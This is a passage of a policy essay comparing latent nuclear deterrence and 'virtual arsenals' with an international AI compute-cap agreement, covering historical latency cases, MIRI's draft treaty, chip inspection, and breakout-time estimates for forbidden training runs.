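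These failures came while the United States still had thousands of warheads and large budgets to maintain them. Keeping skilled staff was also difficult. A commission reported in 1999 that 34 per cent of the complex's scientists and engineers were over 50, compared with 20 per cent nationally, and that about 60 per cent of weapons designers at Los Alamos were between 50 and 65. Weapons designers say people learn their craft by apprenticeship, so a gap of twenty years could remove a generation of teachers. One study of the plant closures concluded that "knowledge walks out the door, and the best leave first." After abolition, managers would have to offer talented engineers careers maintaining the ability to build nuclear weapons without building any.

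All this makes it doubtful that a country could rebuild its old arsenal on schedule, but it's weaker evidence that the country couldn't build any weapon at all. Los Alamos was trying to match exacting Cold War designs without explosive tests. Physicists in the 1940s built bombs with the help of only crude calculating machines, though those bombs were too large for modern missiles. One American expert told Ford the choice was like rebuilding either an F-22 fighter or just a biplane. France tested a simplified warhead in the 1990s, apparently to have a design it could keep making without further tests. A country planning for abolition could do something similar before it disarmed, but to be able to build the weapon decades later, it would have to accept a less capable design and perhaps a return to testing.

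Other nuclear powers keep their workers in practice by giving them regular work. Russia remanufactures its warheads regularly, so none lasts more than about 10 to 15 years. Britain stretches out its projects to provide steady work. The workforce at its Atomic Weapons Establishment had fallen to about a third of its Cold War peak by 2005, when the government committed 350 million pounds a year for three years and set out to hire 1,000 scientists. But both countries can do this only because they have real warheads to work on, and an abolition agreement would end most of that work.

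Immele and Wagner suggest broadening the laboratories' work to include verification, the control of nuclear materials and protection against nuclear terrorism. This is probably the best use of the laboratories' staff in a disarmed world. It would keep physicists and materials scientists employed, but would give staff little practice in machining pits.

### Drills and accidents

Staff would therefore have to practise through drills. Workers could assemble dummy weapons and aircrews could rehearse carrying them, though neighbouring countries might still mistake a drill for rearmament.

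Governments could announce drills beforehand and let inspectors confirm that the fissile material stayed under seal. That should satisfy most neighbours in quiet years, but it might not in a crisis. A country that meant to cheat could use an announced drill as cover to move everything except the fissile material into position, and would be days from a weapon when the inspectors left. A rule against drills during crises would help, but the parties might disagree about whether they were in one.

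Drills also can't reproduce the haste of a real crisis, when a government that believes its rival is ahead may skip safety checks or improvise around a missing part. Warhead designers have to choose between speed and safety years earlier, because features that prevent an accidental explosion or unauthorised use can make a weapon slower to assemble. Ford thinks a designer might treat safety as less important for a weapon meant for quick assembly and early use. But safety seems more important for such a weapon, because tired people working from old manuals would be the most likely to drop something. The lower risk of accidents that Gill valued lasts only while the weapons stay disassembled.

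### Money and attention

Peter Wilson, the RAND writer, expected the success of abolition to undermine the reserve through what he called "out of sight, out of mind". Voters and ministers would lose interest in nuclear matters, and a facility that nobody expected to use would lose its budget to more urgent needs.

There is some evidence for this even without abolition. The United States had a standing requirement that its Nevada test site be ready to resume explosions within two years, but experts told Ford that this readiness had long been more theoretical than real. In 2009 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, warned that the programme for checking ageing warheads was becoming inadequate. Since then, worries about Russia and China have brought far more money into the American complex, so neglect isn't inevitable, but an agreement can hardly rely on mutual fear to maintain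 its reserves.

Some supporters of disarmament would welcome the decay, imagining what Ford calls "stealth disarmament", in which governments agree to abolition because they trust their factories and discover decades later that the factories no longer work. He objects that the decay would be uneven, so one country might find that it alone could still build the bomb. Mazarr thought long-term differences "a rather easy problem to solve", because a gap of a few hundred weapons wouldn't allow either side to disarm the other by striking first. That may be true between large arsenals, but early in a race from zero, the same gap could mean that one side has an arsenal and the other has none.

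### The people who keep the reserve

Harald Müller worried instead that the "arsenal-keepers" would be too durable. He also thought virtual arsenals would keep people believing nuclear war was possible at any time, and might "undo the whole project of a nuclear weapon free world".

Wilson and Müller could both be right. An institution can defend its budget well while doing its job badly, and outsiders would find a weapons laboratory especially hard to judge because its work is secret. The worst outcome would be a reserve that its keepers had enough political influence to preserve but could no longer make work, while other governments still feared it.

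But any agreement would need some of these people. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that its international authority do research on atomic explosives, because inspectors who didn't understand the latest possibilities couldn't recognise a dangerous activity. This suggests a partial answer to Müller, which is to move weapons experts into an international inspectorate. They would still know how to build a bomb, but their careers would depend on the ban and the inspectorate would have no reason to build one.

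The objection that virtual arsenals preserve the division between nuclear and other states is harder to answer. Wilson's idea of limiting deliberate reserves to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would write that division into the agreement. George Perkovich and James Acton give the usual reply, that nuclear powers may be more willing to disarm if they can keep the means to rebuild. Such a bargain could still leave other countries better off than they are now, but it gives them little reason to accept the arrangement as permanent. Even those allowed to hold reserves would be unable to afford the bunkers and duplicate plants.

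### Irreversible disarmament

In 2000 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed that irreversibility should apply to nuclear disarmament. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes a scale, first proposed in 2011, based on how costly and difficult rearming would be. At the bottom, a state takes apart its explosive devices but keeps everything else, including the components. At the top, it abandons its weapons and all the means of producing them. Mazarr's final stage is at the bottom, and Schell's regulated factories are not much higher. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is near the top and rules out a deliberate reserve, because it requires states that give up their weapons to eliminate their weapons facilities or convert them irreversibly.

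Ritchie accepts that no process can guarantee irreversibility, since a state determined enough to rearm could probably do it. He therefore distinguishes total irreversibility, which is unattainable, from adequate irreversibility, which governments can increase by degrees. He proposes that they do this by "unmaking" the weapons complex, which he treats as a network of materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs about what the weapons are for. Such a network falls apart unless people keep funding it, training recruits and persuading politicians that it matters. Ritchie sees the retirement of skilled staff and the loss of funding as part of how a country disarms, whereas Ford sees them as threats to a reserve.

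Schell's argument looks weaker if practical knowledge fades once people stop using it, because governments then have to maintain the deterrence he described as "factory would deter factory" at considerable expense. But fading also makes it more plausible that disarmament could last without such deterrence, which is the goal Schell adopted in his later work.

Slow rearmament isn't necessarily a disadvantage. If both countries need the same time to rebuild, whether eight weeks or five years, that time doesn't affect the window of advantage. Detection should also come much earlier relative to the first weapon when rebuilding is slow, because a violator would spend several years building plants, recruiting specialists and relearning lost processes, which would give inspectors many more chances to notice. This works only if the two countries lose their capacity at a similar rate. A country with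 a large civil nuclear industry would lose less than one without, which is why Ritchie would extend the top of the scale to restrictions on nuclear fuel plants and even power reactors. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty guarantees its members the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and many governments now want more of it to replace fossil fuels.

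## What latent nuclear capacity has done in practice

No group of rival nuclear powers has ever given up its weapons and kept only the means to rebuild them, so nobody has seen weaponless deterrence succeed or fail. In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann accepts that a direct test is close to impossible and that people arguing about a disarmed world have to rely mostly on logic. Researchers can, however, study countries that could have built the bomb but didn't, in a world where others had it. They call the ability to build it nuclear latency.

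These countries are an imperfect guide to a disarmed world. Germany and Japan have a nuclear-armed ally, so it's hard to tell how much of their safety comes from their own capacity. Other latent states face opponents that already have nuclear weapons, which may make their capacity look weaker than it would against a disarmed opponent. The temptation to build a bomb is even harder to judge, because a country that builds one today becomes the tenth nuclear power, while in a disarmed world it would be the only one.

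South Africa comes closest to having given up nuclear weapons while keeping the capacity to build them. It is the only country to have fully dismantled nuclear bombs it built itself, and it kept highly enriched uranium afterwards. It hasn't rebuilt the bombs, but it had no nuclear-armed neighbour to race against.

### The American hedge

The United States has relied partly on latent capacity since the end of the Cold War. Ford traces the policy to the 1991 START treaty with Moscow, when American planners combined smaller deployed forces with a large reserve. The Clinton administration's 1994 Nuclear Posture Review called this "lead and hedge". The country would lead in making reductions but keep stored warheads, and enough missiles and aircraft to carry them, in case relations with Russia worsened.

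The George W. Bush administration later planned to hedge less with stored warheads and more with facilities that could design and make new ones. In its 2010 review, the Obama administration also expected that restored plants would allow further cuts in the reserve.

The US stockpile fell from 5,113 warheads in September 2009 to 3,748 in September 2023, by government figures, before the new plants were ready. Los Alamos was still well short of its planned output of warhead cores. This weakens the claim that production capacity made the reductions possible. The promise of new plants may have been enough to satisfy cautious officials, or the reserve may have been larger than needed. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review dropped hedging against an uncertain future as a formal role for nuclear weapons, but the United States kept its stored warheads. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian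 deployed forces, expired in February 2026, so it no longer prevents either country from putting stored warheads back on its missiles.

American governments let potential weapons replace some of their stored ones, as Kahn might have predicted, while keeping well over a thousand warheads deployed. The RAND writers speculated in 1993 that the United States might already be carrying out something like unilateral virtual abolition, which now looks much too strong.

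### India and Pakistan

South Asia is a better comparison, because for about a decade India and Pakistan, two hostile neighbours, could each assemble nuclear weapons quickly but had not openly deployed any. James Woolsey, then director of the CIA, said in 1993 that both could assemble them within a very short time. He thought there was very little difference between having assembled weapons and being able to assemble them within days.

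India and Pakistan did not go to war during a serious crisis over Kashmir in 1990. Some scholars credit the weapons that each suspected the other of having, although American envoys were also urging both governments to step back. Fuhrmann calls this deterrence by doubt, in which an attacker holds back because it can't be certain that its opponent is still unarmed. Doubt would be much less useful in Schell's world, where inspectors would be trying to remove it.

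India began a series of nuclear tests on 11 May 1998. Pakistan responded with its own tests only seventeen days later, despite heavy American pressure not to. This is about the clearest example of a state matching a rival's step from latent to open capacity. Schell was right to think that a frightened government with the means to respond would do so.

But India went ahead, even though its leaders knew that Pakistan could probably respond. They had other reasons to test, including China's arsenal and India's standing in the world. The threat that Pakistan would match India was not enough on its own to make India's expected loss larger than its gain. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it wasn't breaking an agreement. A treaty with penalties might have changed its decision.

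India and Pakistan fought a limited war at Kargil in 1999, the year after both openly tested nuclear weapons. We therefore can't assume that tested weapons kept them more peaceful than unassembled ones had, but one pair of countries over a few years can't settle the question.

### Japan and its ally

Japan has large civil nuclear plants and no nuclear weapons. In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Japan could make at least a crude bomb within a year. Other analysts have suggested two years, or less than six months. The estimates vary this much even though Japan's plants have been open to international inspectors throughout, which shows how difficult it would be to write a rebuilding time into a treaty.

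North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice hurried to Tokyo to confirm that the United States would defend Japan, and Japanese Foreign Minister Taro Aso said that Japan was "absolutely not considering" nuclear weapons. According to Ford, Japan benefited from American fears that it might use its capacity to build them, an effect he calls "proto-deterrence".

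The United States had strong reasons to reassure Japan in any case, so a single visit is weak evidence. Fuhrmann's larger comparison in *Influence Without Arms* (2024) supports the same conclusion. After American allies became able to make fissile material, the number of US troops stationed there rose, following a short delay. He interprets this as a US attempt to dissuade them from building a bomb.

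Japan got a stronger promise from the United States, which had thousands of nuclear weapons. If the United States had disarmed too, it could still have sent troops, but it could not have offered the nuclear guarantee that made a Japanese bomb seem unnecessary. Reassuring an ally is also easier than deterring an enemy. A Japanese defence official once warned that Japan would start building nuclear weapons if a North Korean missile hit its soil. Fuhrmann would call this threat deterrence by proliferation, but nobody can tell whether it has affected North Korea.

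### The ban on biological weapons

Some supporters of virtual arsenals cite the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975 without inspectors, as a precedent. It is a poor precedent because of what happened when a major power cheated.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. A 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk made Western governments suspicious. They got their first detailed account from a Soviet scientist who defected to Britain in 1989, fourteen years after the treaty took effect. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

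The United States had given up its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969 and did not restart it in response to the Soviet violation. Instead, it joined Britain in pressing Moscow to close its own programme and open the sites to visits. The United States had nuclear weapons, and its military had never valued biological weapons very highly, so matching the violation would have gained it little.

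The ban therefore survived a large violation without anyone rearming in response, which is the step Schell's scheme depends on. This is encouraging for arms control, since agreements can last without that step, but much less encouraging for supporters of virtual arsenals, because a government can't count on its rivals rebuilding a banned weapon just because they can.

### Counting latent states

Since cases like these can be read in several ways, political scientists have looked for patterns across many countries. *Almost Nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach 2015) introduced a dataset of all known uranium enrichment and plutonium reprocessing plants built worldwide between 1939 and 2012. Its 253 entries range from small laboratories to commercial plants. Fuhrmann's later work counts 33 countries that have had such a plant, while Mehta and Whitlark count 31. A more serious problem than this small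 difference is that a country with one laboratory may count as latent alongside a country that could make dozens of bombs a year.

In their 2017 article *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, Mehta and Whitlark compared measures of latency with a range of military and bargaining outcomes. They concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence" and was no substitute for an operational arsenal.

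The effects of latent nuclear capacity are difficult to separate from its causes. A government might build an enrichment plant because its neighbour is threatening it. If the threats continue, a simple comparison of countries with and without plants will associate the plant with danger, even if it made the country safer. The bias can also make plants look protective, since rich and well-protected countries build them to fuel their power stations. Comparisons therefore need to account for why governments wanted the technology, which *Causes of Nuclear Latency* (Fuhrmann 2024) examines in 22 cases.

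In his own test, he tries to reduce this problem by studying pairs of rival countries between 1946 and 2010. He matched each pair in which one country became latent with similar pairs in which neither had, then compared how relations changed in both groups. In an invented example, a pair's relations improve by six points on some scale after one country builds an enrichment plant, while similar pairs improve by two points over the same years. He would attribute the four-point difference to latency. The method works only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

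Fuhrmann measured relations between rivals by how similarly they voted at the United Nations. When the latent country wasn't racing to build a bomb, the alignment of their foreign policies improved by 8 to 12 per cent over at least the next six years, but when it was racing, alignment worsened by 10 to 32 per cent. Countries that weren't racing also had fewer international crises, and their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons. Those that were racing deterred conflict much less reliably and faced a substantial risk of attack.

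This may explain why Mehta and Whitlark found so little benefit. A study that combines restrained and racing countries can find almost no average effect, even if latency matters a great deal to both. Taking the midpoints of Fuhrmann's ranges, a gain of 10 per cent and a loss of 21 per cent cancel out when the proportion p of restrained countries satisfies

10p = 21(1 − p), or p ≈ 68 per cent

The two studies used different outcomes, so this only illustrates the possibility.

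Fuhrmann's estimates also have weaknesses. UN votes are only indirect evidence about decisions to go to war. A country may hold back because relations with its rival are already improving, and matching countries on their measured characteristics can't rule that out. Deterrence also depends on what rivals believe a country intends, while his data record what the country was actually doing. He acknowledges this, points out that Israeli officials have disagreed about Iran's intentions, and treats the statistics as secondary to his case studies.

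The condition of restraint is especially hard for deliberate reserves to meet. Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, considers Germany, the Netherlands and Japan particularly well placed to benefit from latency, partly because hardly anyone thinks they are trying to build a bomb. A state that stored finished components and trained crews to assemble them would find it harder to convince others that it was not trying to build one. Mazarr's treaty would make such stores legal and open to inspectors, which should help. Even so, Fuhrmann's favourable results come mostly from countries that had not gone nearly so far, so supporters of virtual arsenals should be careful about relying on them.

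Countries can also use latency to bargain. Volpe (2023) studied countries that tried to win concessions from the superpowers by threatening to acquire nuclear weapons. Some succeeded, but many failed. The successes are a problem for a disarmament treaty because they give other governments a reason to make their reserves look threatening when they want concessions.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

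A latent state may be attacked before it can build a weapon. Using a database he compiled with the political scientist Sarah Kreps, Fuhrmann counts eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered a preventive attack on an opponent's nuclear plants. In some of these cases the government didn't attack, so the count can't be used as a rate of attack.

The best-known attack is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Fuhrmann dates Iraq's determined effort to build a bomb from then until the Gulf War. The attack may have removed one route to a weapon and strengthened Saddam Hussein's resolve to find another. If so, a strike meant to stop Iraq from arming helped turn its latent programme into a weapons programme, much as Schelling feared would happen in a disarmed world.

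Iraq also tried something close to emergency reconstitution. Immediately after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam ordered a crash programme to produce a crude bomb by April 1991. The possibility worried American commanders, including General Norman Schwarzkopf, who wondered whether Iraq might use a nuclear device against his troops. They attacked anyway and had liberated Kuwait by the end of February, several weeks before Iraq's target date. Fuhrmann thinks it is unclear whether Iraq would have had a bomb even if the war had lasted several more months.

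Iran's former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani had said that mastering the production of nuclear fuel would make attacking the country "foolhardy", but in June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed its enrichment sites. Iran had uranium enriched close to weapons grade, though American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that it wasn't building a bomb. Its nuclear capacity may have discouraged attacks in earlier years, but that capacity was what Israel and the United States targeted in 2025. Fuhrmann could reply that Iran had failed to convince its enemies of its restraint. Mehta and Whitlark had warned years earlier that latency was more likely to harm Iran than to protect it.

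These attacks are weaker evidence about a balance between major powers, because the attackers had far stronger air forces than their targets. Bombing a Russian or American reserve would risk a large conventional war. Under an abolition treaty, attacking a proven violator would also enforce the treaty, which could make cheating less attractive. But a government might attack a legal reserve because of what it suspected the owner would do next, which is why Israel bombed Osirak.

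### What the cases imply for Schell's premises

Schell's proposal depended on other states noticing a breach in time. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long a large violation can remain partly hidden, but nuclear plants have been easier to find. The United States had known about Iran's secret enrichment plant near Qom for three years when it announced the discovery in 2009. In a disarmed world, however, former nuclear powers that still had nuclear material would be the violators most likely to escape notice, because they could rearm without building a new plant.

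His argument also depends on governments responding to a violation by rebuilding. Pakistan did respond, but the United States chose not to when the banned weapon was biological. In a third case, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, vowed in 1961 to obtain nuclear weapons at any cost if Israel did. By 1967 Israel was widely thought to have its first bomb, yet Egypt never built one. Nasser lacked the plants to carry out his threat, as most countries would. Eighteen countries have tried to enrich uranium with centrifuges and only seven have succeeded, taking an average of ten years to reach a first demonstration plant. Only former nuclear powers and a few countries with advanced civil industries could therefore be expected to match a violator quickly, and everyone else would have to depend on them.

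The evidence is weakest on whether the violator would foresee all this. Leaders talk about latency as a deterrent, and a secret Brazilian government paper from 1978 described it as a source of bargaining power, but such statements don't show that a country's opponents take its latent capacity into account. Michael Quinlan, a former British defence official, thought weaponless deterrence required a worldwide "long-sighted wisdom" that it would be imprudent to count on. Fuhrmann agrees that foresight is a problem and adds that a leader may discount a punishment that arrives after he has left office.

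Visible activity seems to make latent capacity a better deterrent. In the early 1980s Argentina and Belgium could probably have built a bomb in about the same time, but Argentina had an active programme to produce fissile material and Belgium had closed its reprocessing plant. Argentina worried other governments, while Fuhrmann finds no sign that anyone thought about a Belgian bomb. A reserve is unlikely to deter if everyone has forgotten it, but the activity that reminds other countries of it is also more likely to alarm its neighbours.

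Schell's premise about the violator's motives fits these cases poorly. India wanted status and protection from China, and North Korea feared the United States. North Korean officials once showed visiting Americans a jar of plutonium and told them they had now seen the country's deterrent. North Korea first tested a weapon a few years later, so its leaders evidently didn't think the plutonium was enough.

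Fuhrmann is nevertheless fairly optimistic. He thinks states in a disarmed world could still use latent capacity for nuclear deterrence, much as they now use assembled weapons. He makes an important exception for countries that fear a rapid invasion, which would need to be able to build a bomb within days.

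## What an AI reserve would consist of

To be able to build a nuclear weapon within days, a country would have to store nearly finished components. The chips in an AI reserve are already finished, and most are in use in data centres. To train a model above a compute cap, a government would also need methods, data, people who know how to run the training, and perhaps the weights of an existing model to build on. It would need chip factories too if the effort lasted more than a few years.

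### The parts of a reserve

| Part | Can inspectors count it? | Can they seal or destroy it? | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes in large clusters, hardly at all in very small ones | Yes, both | Hours after a shutdown, weeks or months from storage |
| Model weights | No | Only the copies they know about | Hours from a copy, months by retraining |
| Training methods and data | No | Only the copies they know about | Hours from a copy, unknown if every copy is gone |
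| Skilled people | Roughly | No, but governments can pay them to do other work | Weeks to rehire, years to train |
| Chip factories | Yes | Yes, both | A decade or more after dismantling |

The ten-year figure for chip factories comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The other times are rough guesses.

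How easily inspectors can find chips depends largely on how many are in one place. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Outsiders can already account for part of the world's stock. According to *Largest AI Data Center*, buyers had acquired the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s by the end of 2025, and its dataset of known sites covers 5.2 million, or 26 per cent. The dataset concentrates on the biggest sites, so most of the remainder is presumably in smaller ones rather than hidden. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute.

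Governments could count chips more accurately than outsiders by demanding sales records, but those records would still miss smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded 3.8 billion dollars of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only 0.6 billion dollars of exports. The gap is consistent with more than 3 billion dollars' worth of smuggled chips. At the 2025 price of about 500,000 dollars for sixteen H100s, 3 billion dollars would buy around 96,000 of them.

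Buildings and power connections are easy to see and disconnect. An owner can restore them in hours if they were only shut down, but may need years to rebuild them if they were demolished.

Weights are much harder to control. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a single drive. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and they expect many of these to have been released for anyone to download. A treaty could order companies to delete the rest, but inspectors could never show that no copy had survived, and nuclear inspectors would have the same trouble with missing plutonium.

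Training methods and data are just as easy to copy. But some of the know-how, such as what to do when a training run goes wrong after several weeks, has never been written down, and few people have it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers. They also quote David Luan, who ran an Amazon research laboratory and said he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a leading model with "a giant dollar amount of compute". Inspectors could keep track of each person in a group that small. After the Cold War, the International Science and Technology Center paid Soviet nuclear scientists to do peaceful research, and a similar program might work for AI engineers.

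Unlike weapons designers after abolition, AI engineers could stay in practice by running existing models and training small ones below the cap. They might still lose some of their skill in managing the largest training runs.

Chip factories are probably the easiest part to inspect, because so few companies make the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and two or three firms make most of the fast memory used with them. These bottlenecks won't last for ever, because China is building its own supply chain.

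### Destroying, storing or using the chips

An agreement that required its parties to destroy their AI chips would achieve little if the factories kept running. Suppose that chips last four years and the industry only replaces a stock of 20 million. It then produces 5 million a year, or nearly 100,000 a week. A country that controlled that output could have enough chips for a large cluster within weeks, though it would also need time to install them. Destroying chips gives a long breakout time only if the factories are destroyed too, and that would end the AI services that hospitals and banks use as well as the dangerous training.

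Another possibility is to switch the chips off and store them under seal. This is the closest equivalent to Mazarr's stored warhead components. Inspection is simple because nobody has a legitimate reason to break the seals, but the owner pays for equipment that earns nothing. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100s cost about $3.1 billion. If newer chips make them obsolete in four years, the owner loses nearly $800 million a year. Governments might pay that for a modest reserve, but companies wouldn't do so voluntarily.

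The parties could instead let the chips keep running permitted work, mainly existing models. This work would help pay for the reserve, but the owner could switch to forbidden training by loading a different program. Inspectors can make this harder by allowing only slow network cables. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster links between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables would restrict a data centre to permitted work. The reconstitution time is then roughly the time it takes to replace the cables, presumably days or weeks for a large site.

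Diverting chips would also disrupt ordinary business. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an Epoch researcher said that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips. He thought it "would be pretty irresponsible" for OpenAI to tie up about half its chips for three months on one run, because it needs them to serve customers and test ideas. A government in a crisis might accept the disruption, but the company's customers would probably notice it.

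### MIRI's draft agreement

The MIRI draft chooses permitted work. Its aim is to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until someone can build it safely. It has four main limits:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may add more than 10²³ FLOP of further training to a model that predates the agreement.
- Anyone planning a run above 10²² FLOP must report it and obtain approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.
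- Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared and monitored facility. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), that is about the size of the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory.

The parties would have 120 days to register and consolidate their clusters. Companies would keep ownership of their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move them and use them remotely. If inspectors couldn't verify what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. Factories could keep producing chips under supervision, but the governing council could limit annual output to prevent stockpiling for a breakout.

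The agreement therefore leaves a very large reserve, though Scher and colleagues, who drafted it, neither call it that nor want it as a deterrent. The latency is incidental, since the chips are kept because they are useful. The drafters considered shutting down production and destroying existing chips, but decided that a longer breakout time was not clearly worth the loss, because they think inspectors can track chips and verify their use.

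The draft also gives the parties no right to use the reserve in the way Schell intended. A state that answered a violation by training above the cap would itself be violating the agreement. The rule reflects the drafters' view that a superintelligence built now would probably kill everyone, including its makers, so building a second one would not help. The permitted responses escalate from sanctions to cyber or military attacks on the violator's hardware. Reconstitution would still be physically possible, however, and the drafters admit that leaders who suspected a secret project might consider abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

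A state that wanted to withdraw would have to give twelve months' notice, then hand over or destroy its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. It would therefore lose the means to rearm, which Schell's proposal would have let every party keep. This would be hard to enforce, because a state that intended to defy the agreement could also refuse to hand anything over. The drafters mention stronger options, including placing kill switches in each other's clusters and locating data centres in third countries, where other governments could seize or destroy them if a party withdrew. The planners of 1946, by contrast, wanted plants on each power's territory so that each power could seize its own.

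### How long a forbidden run would take

The time T for a training run is

T = F ÷ (N × s × u)

where F is the total FLOP, N the number of chips, s the speed of each and u the share of that speed they achieve in practice. With s at 10¹⁵ operations a second and u at 40 per cent, sixteen chips do 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and need about 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or five years, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues get only two years for the same job, because they assume less precise arithmetic, which roughly doubles the speed, and 50 per cent utilisation. Either way, a small unregistered cluster is a poor tool for breaking the cap.

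| Number of H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2,500 years | 6,400 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 years | 10 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 145 days | 376 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 14 days | 38 days |

The figure of 5 × 10²⁶ is an estimate for xAI's Grok 4 by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. Grok 4 was the largest publicly estimated run in September 2025 and was still at the top of Epoch's list in July 2026. Developers have probably trained larger models since. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives an informal guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ for a more recent model, "probably Mythos 5". Even Epoch's figures can be very uncertain. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* gives a range from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶, based on remarks about what the model cost.

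The times in the table assume that the chips work together perfectly at any scale, but this gets harder as clusters grow. They also cover only the final training run. Epoch notes in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* that OpenAI probably used more computation to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, including experiments, although GPT-5's final run was smaller. A state with tested methods could skip many of these experiments.

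Existing data centres are large enough for the faster rows. Lee (2025) calculated that the largest could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs a month, and expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage more than 225 a month by the end of 2027. Training GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so each of those runs would exceed MIRI's cap at least tenfold.

A violator with a large data centre could therefore cross the cap before most officials had heard from the inspectors. But a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would give the violator little advantage, since dozens already exist. Catching up with the leading models from scratch would take months, even with 100,000 chips, and that breakout time is more useful to compare with a nuclear programme's.

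### How chips differ from warheads

Because chips earn money while held in reserve, the reserve doesn't need a special budget and is less likely than a weapons laboratory to decay through neglect. But its keepers would mostly be cloud companies and their customers, who would oppose any reduction in the reserve. They are a much larger group than Müller's "arsenal-keepers".

Chips also age faster than nuclear material. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, while AI chips usually have a working life of a few years. A state that stopped buying them would lose much of its reserve within a decade, so limits on production would gradually reduce every party's capacity. The MIRI draft also bans research into more efficient chips. If that ban held, chips would still wear out but wouldn't become obsolete, and storing them would cost less than in the earlier example.

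Better algorithms can raise the power of the reserve without any change that inspectors could count. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen threefold each year. At that rate, t years of progress make one FLOP worth 3ᵗ of today's. A permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a run of 5 × 10²⁶ with today's methods when

3ᵗ = 500, or t ≈ 5.7 years

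The threshold of 16 chips would also become less effective. To give the same assurance, it would have to fall to about five chips after one year and two after two years, and eventually inspectors would be concerned with home computers. This is why the draft restricts research as well as chips. A research ban should slow progress considerably, since the threefold rate comes from a period when thousands of people were publishing and testing ideas freely. If progress slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the cap would take about fifteen years to weaken by the same amount. But progress can also come in jumps, and a rival might keep one secret. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, is thought to have cut the computation required about sevenfold by itself.

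A stored AI model, unlike a stored warhead core, can help design its successor by writing code and suggesting experiments. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it wasn't obvious that existing models were capable enough for this to matter much. Models have since become considerably more useful to researchers, so a reserve that includes today's weights contains some of the labour for breaking the agreement as well as the machinery. This ability also makes permitted work harder to police, because inspectors would have to distinguish a model writing banking software from one improving a training method.

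The last difference affects what counts as breakout. A warhead is either ready or not, and a nuclear test can publicly show which. A model becomes more capable throughout its training, and nobody knows in advance how much computation would make it dangerous. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity, and no one can safely test whether a model meets that definition. With 100,000 chips, it would take seven hours to reach the legal limit and 145 days to train a model on the scale of Grok 4, but the time needed to reach superintelligence is unknown. Without a figure for B, nobody can use the formula to calculate the window of advantage. A responding government also couldn't be sure what it had to match.

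### Is AI the kind of thing a treaty can cap?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that the whole comparison is a category error. Arms control works by counting weapons and setting limits on them, they write, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability, more like an industrial base. One model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, "with no inspectable change in inventory". (They say that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument, which at least illustrates how general the capability is.)

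Dodge and Hochberg are right about finished models, and their example is a good reason not to build an agreement around counting them. It is less persuasive about chips. They claim that GPU-hours (computing time on AI chips) are unsuited to inspections or ceilings, but they also want the United States and its allies to deny China chips and the machines that make them. A government that can track chips well enough to keep them from a rival can probably track them well enough to count them. Dodge and Hochberg could reply that a treaty, unlike export controls, depends on China's honesty. That is a serious objection to trusting China, but it doesn't show that AI is the wrong kind of thing to limit.

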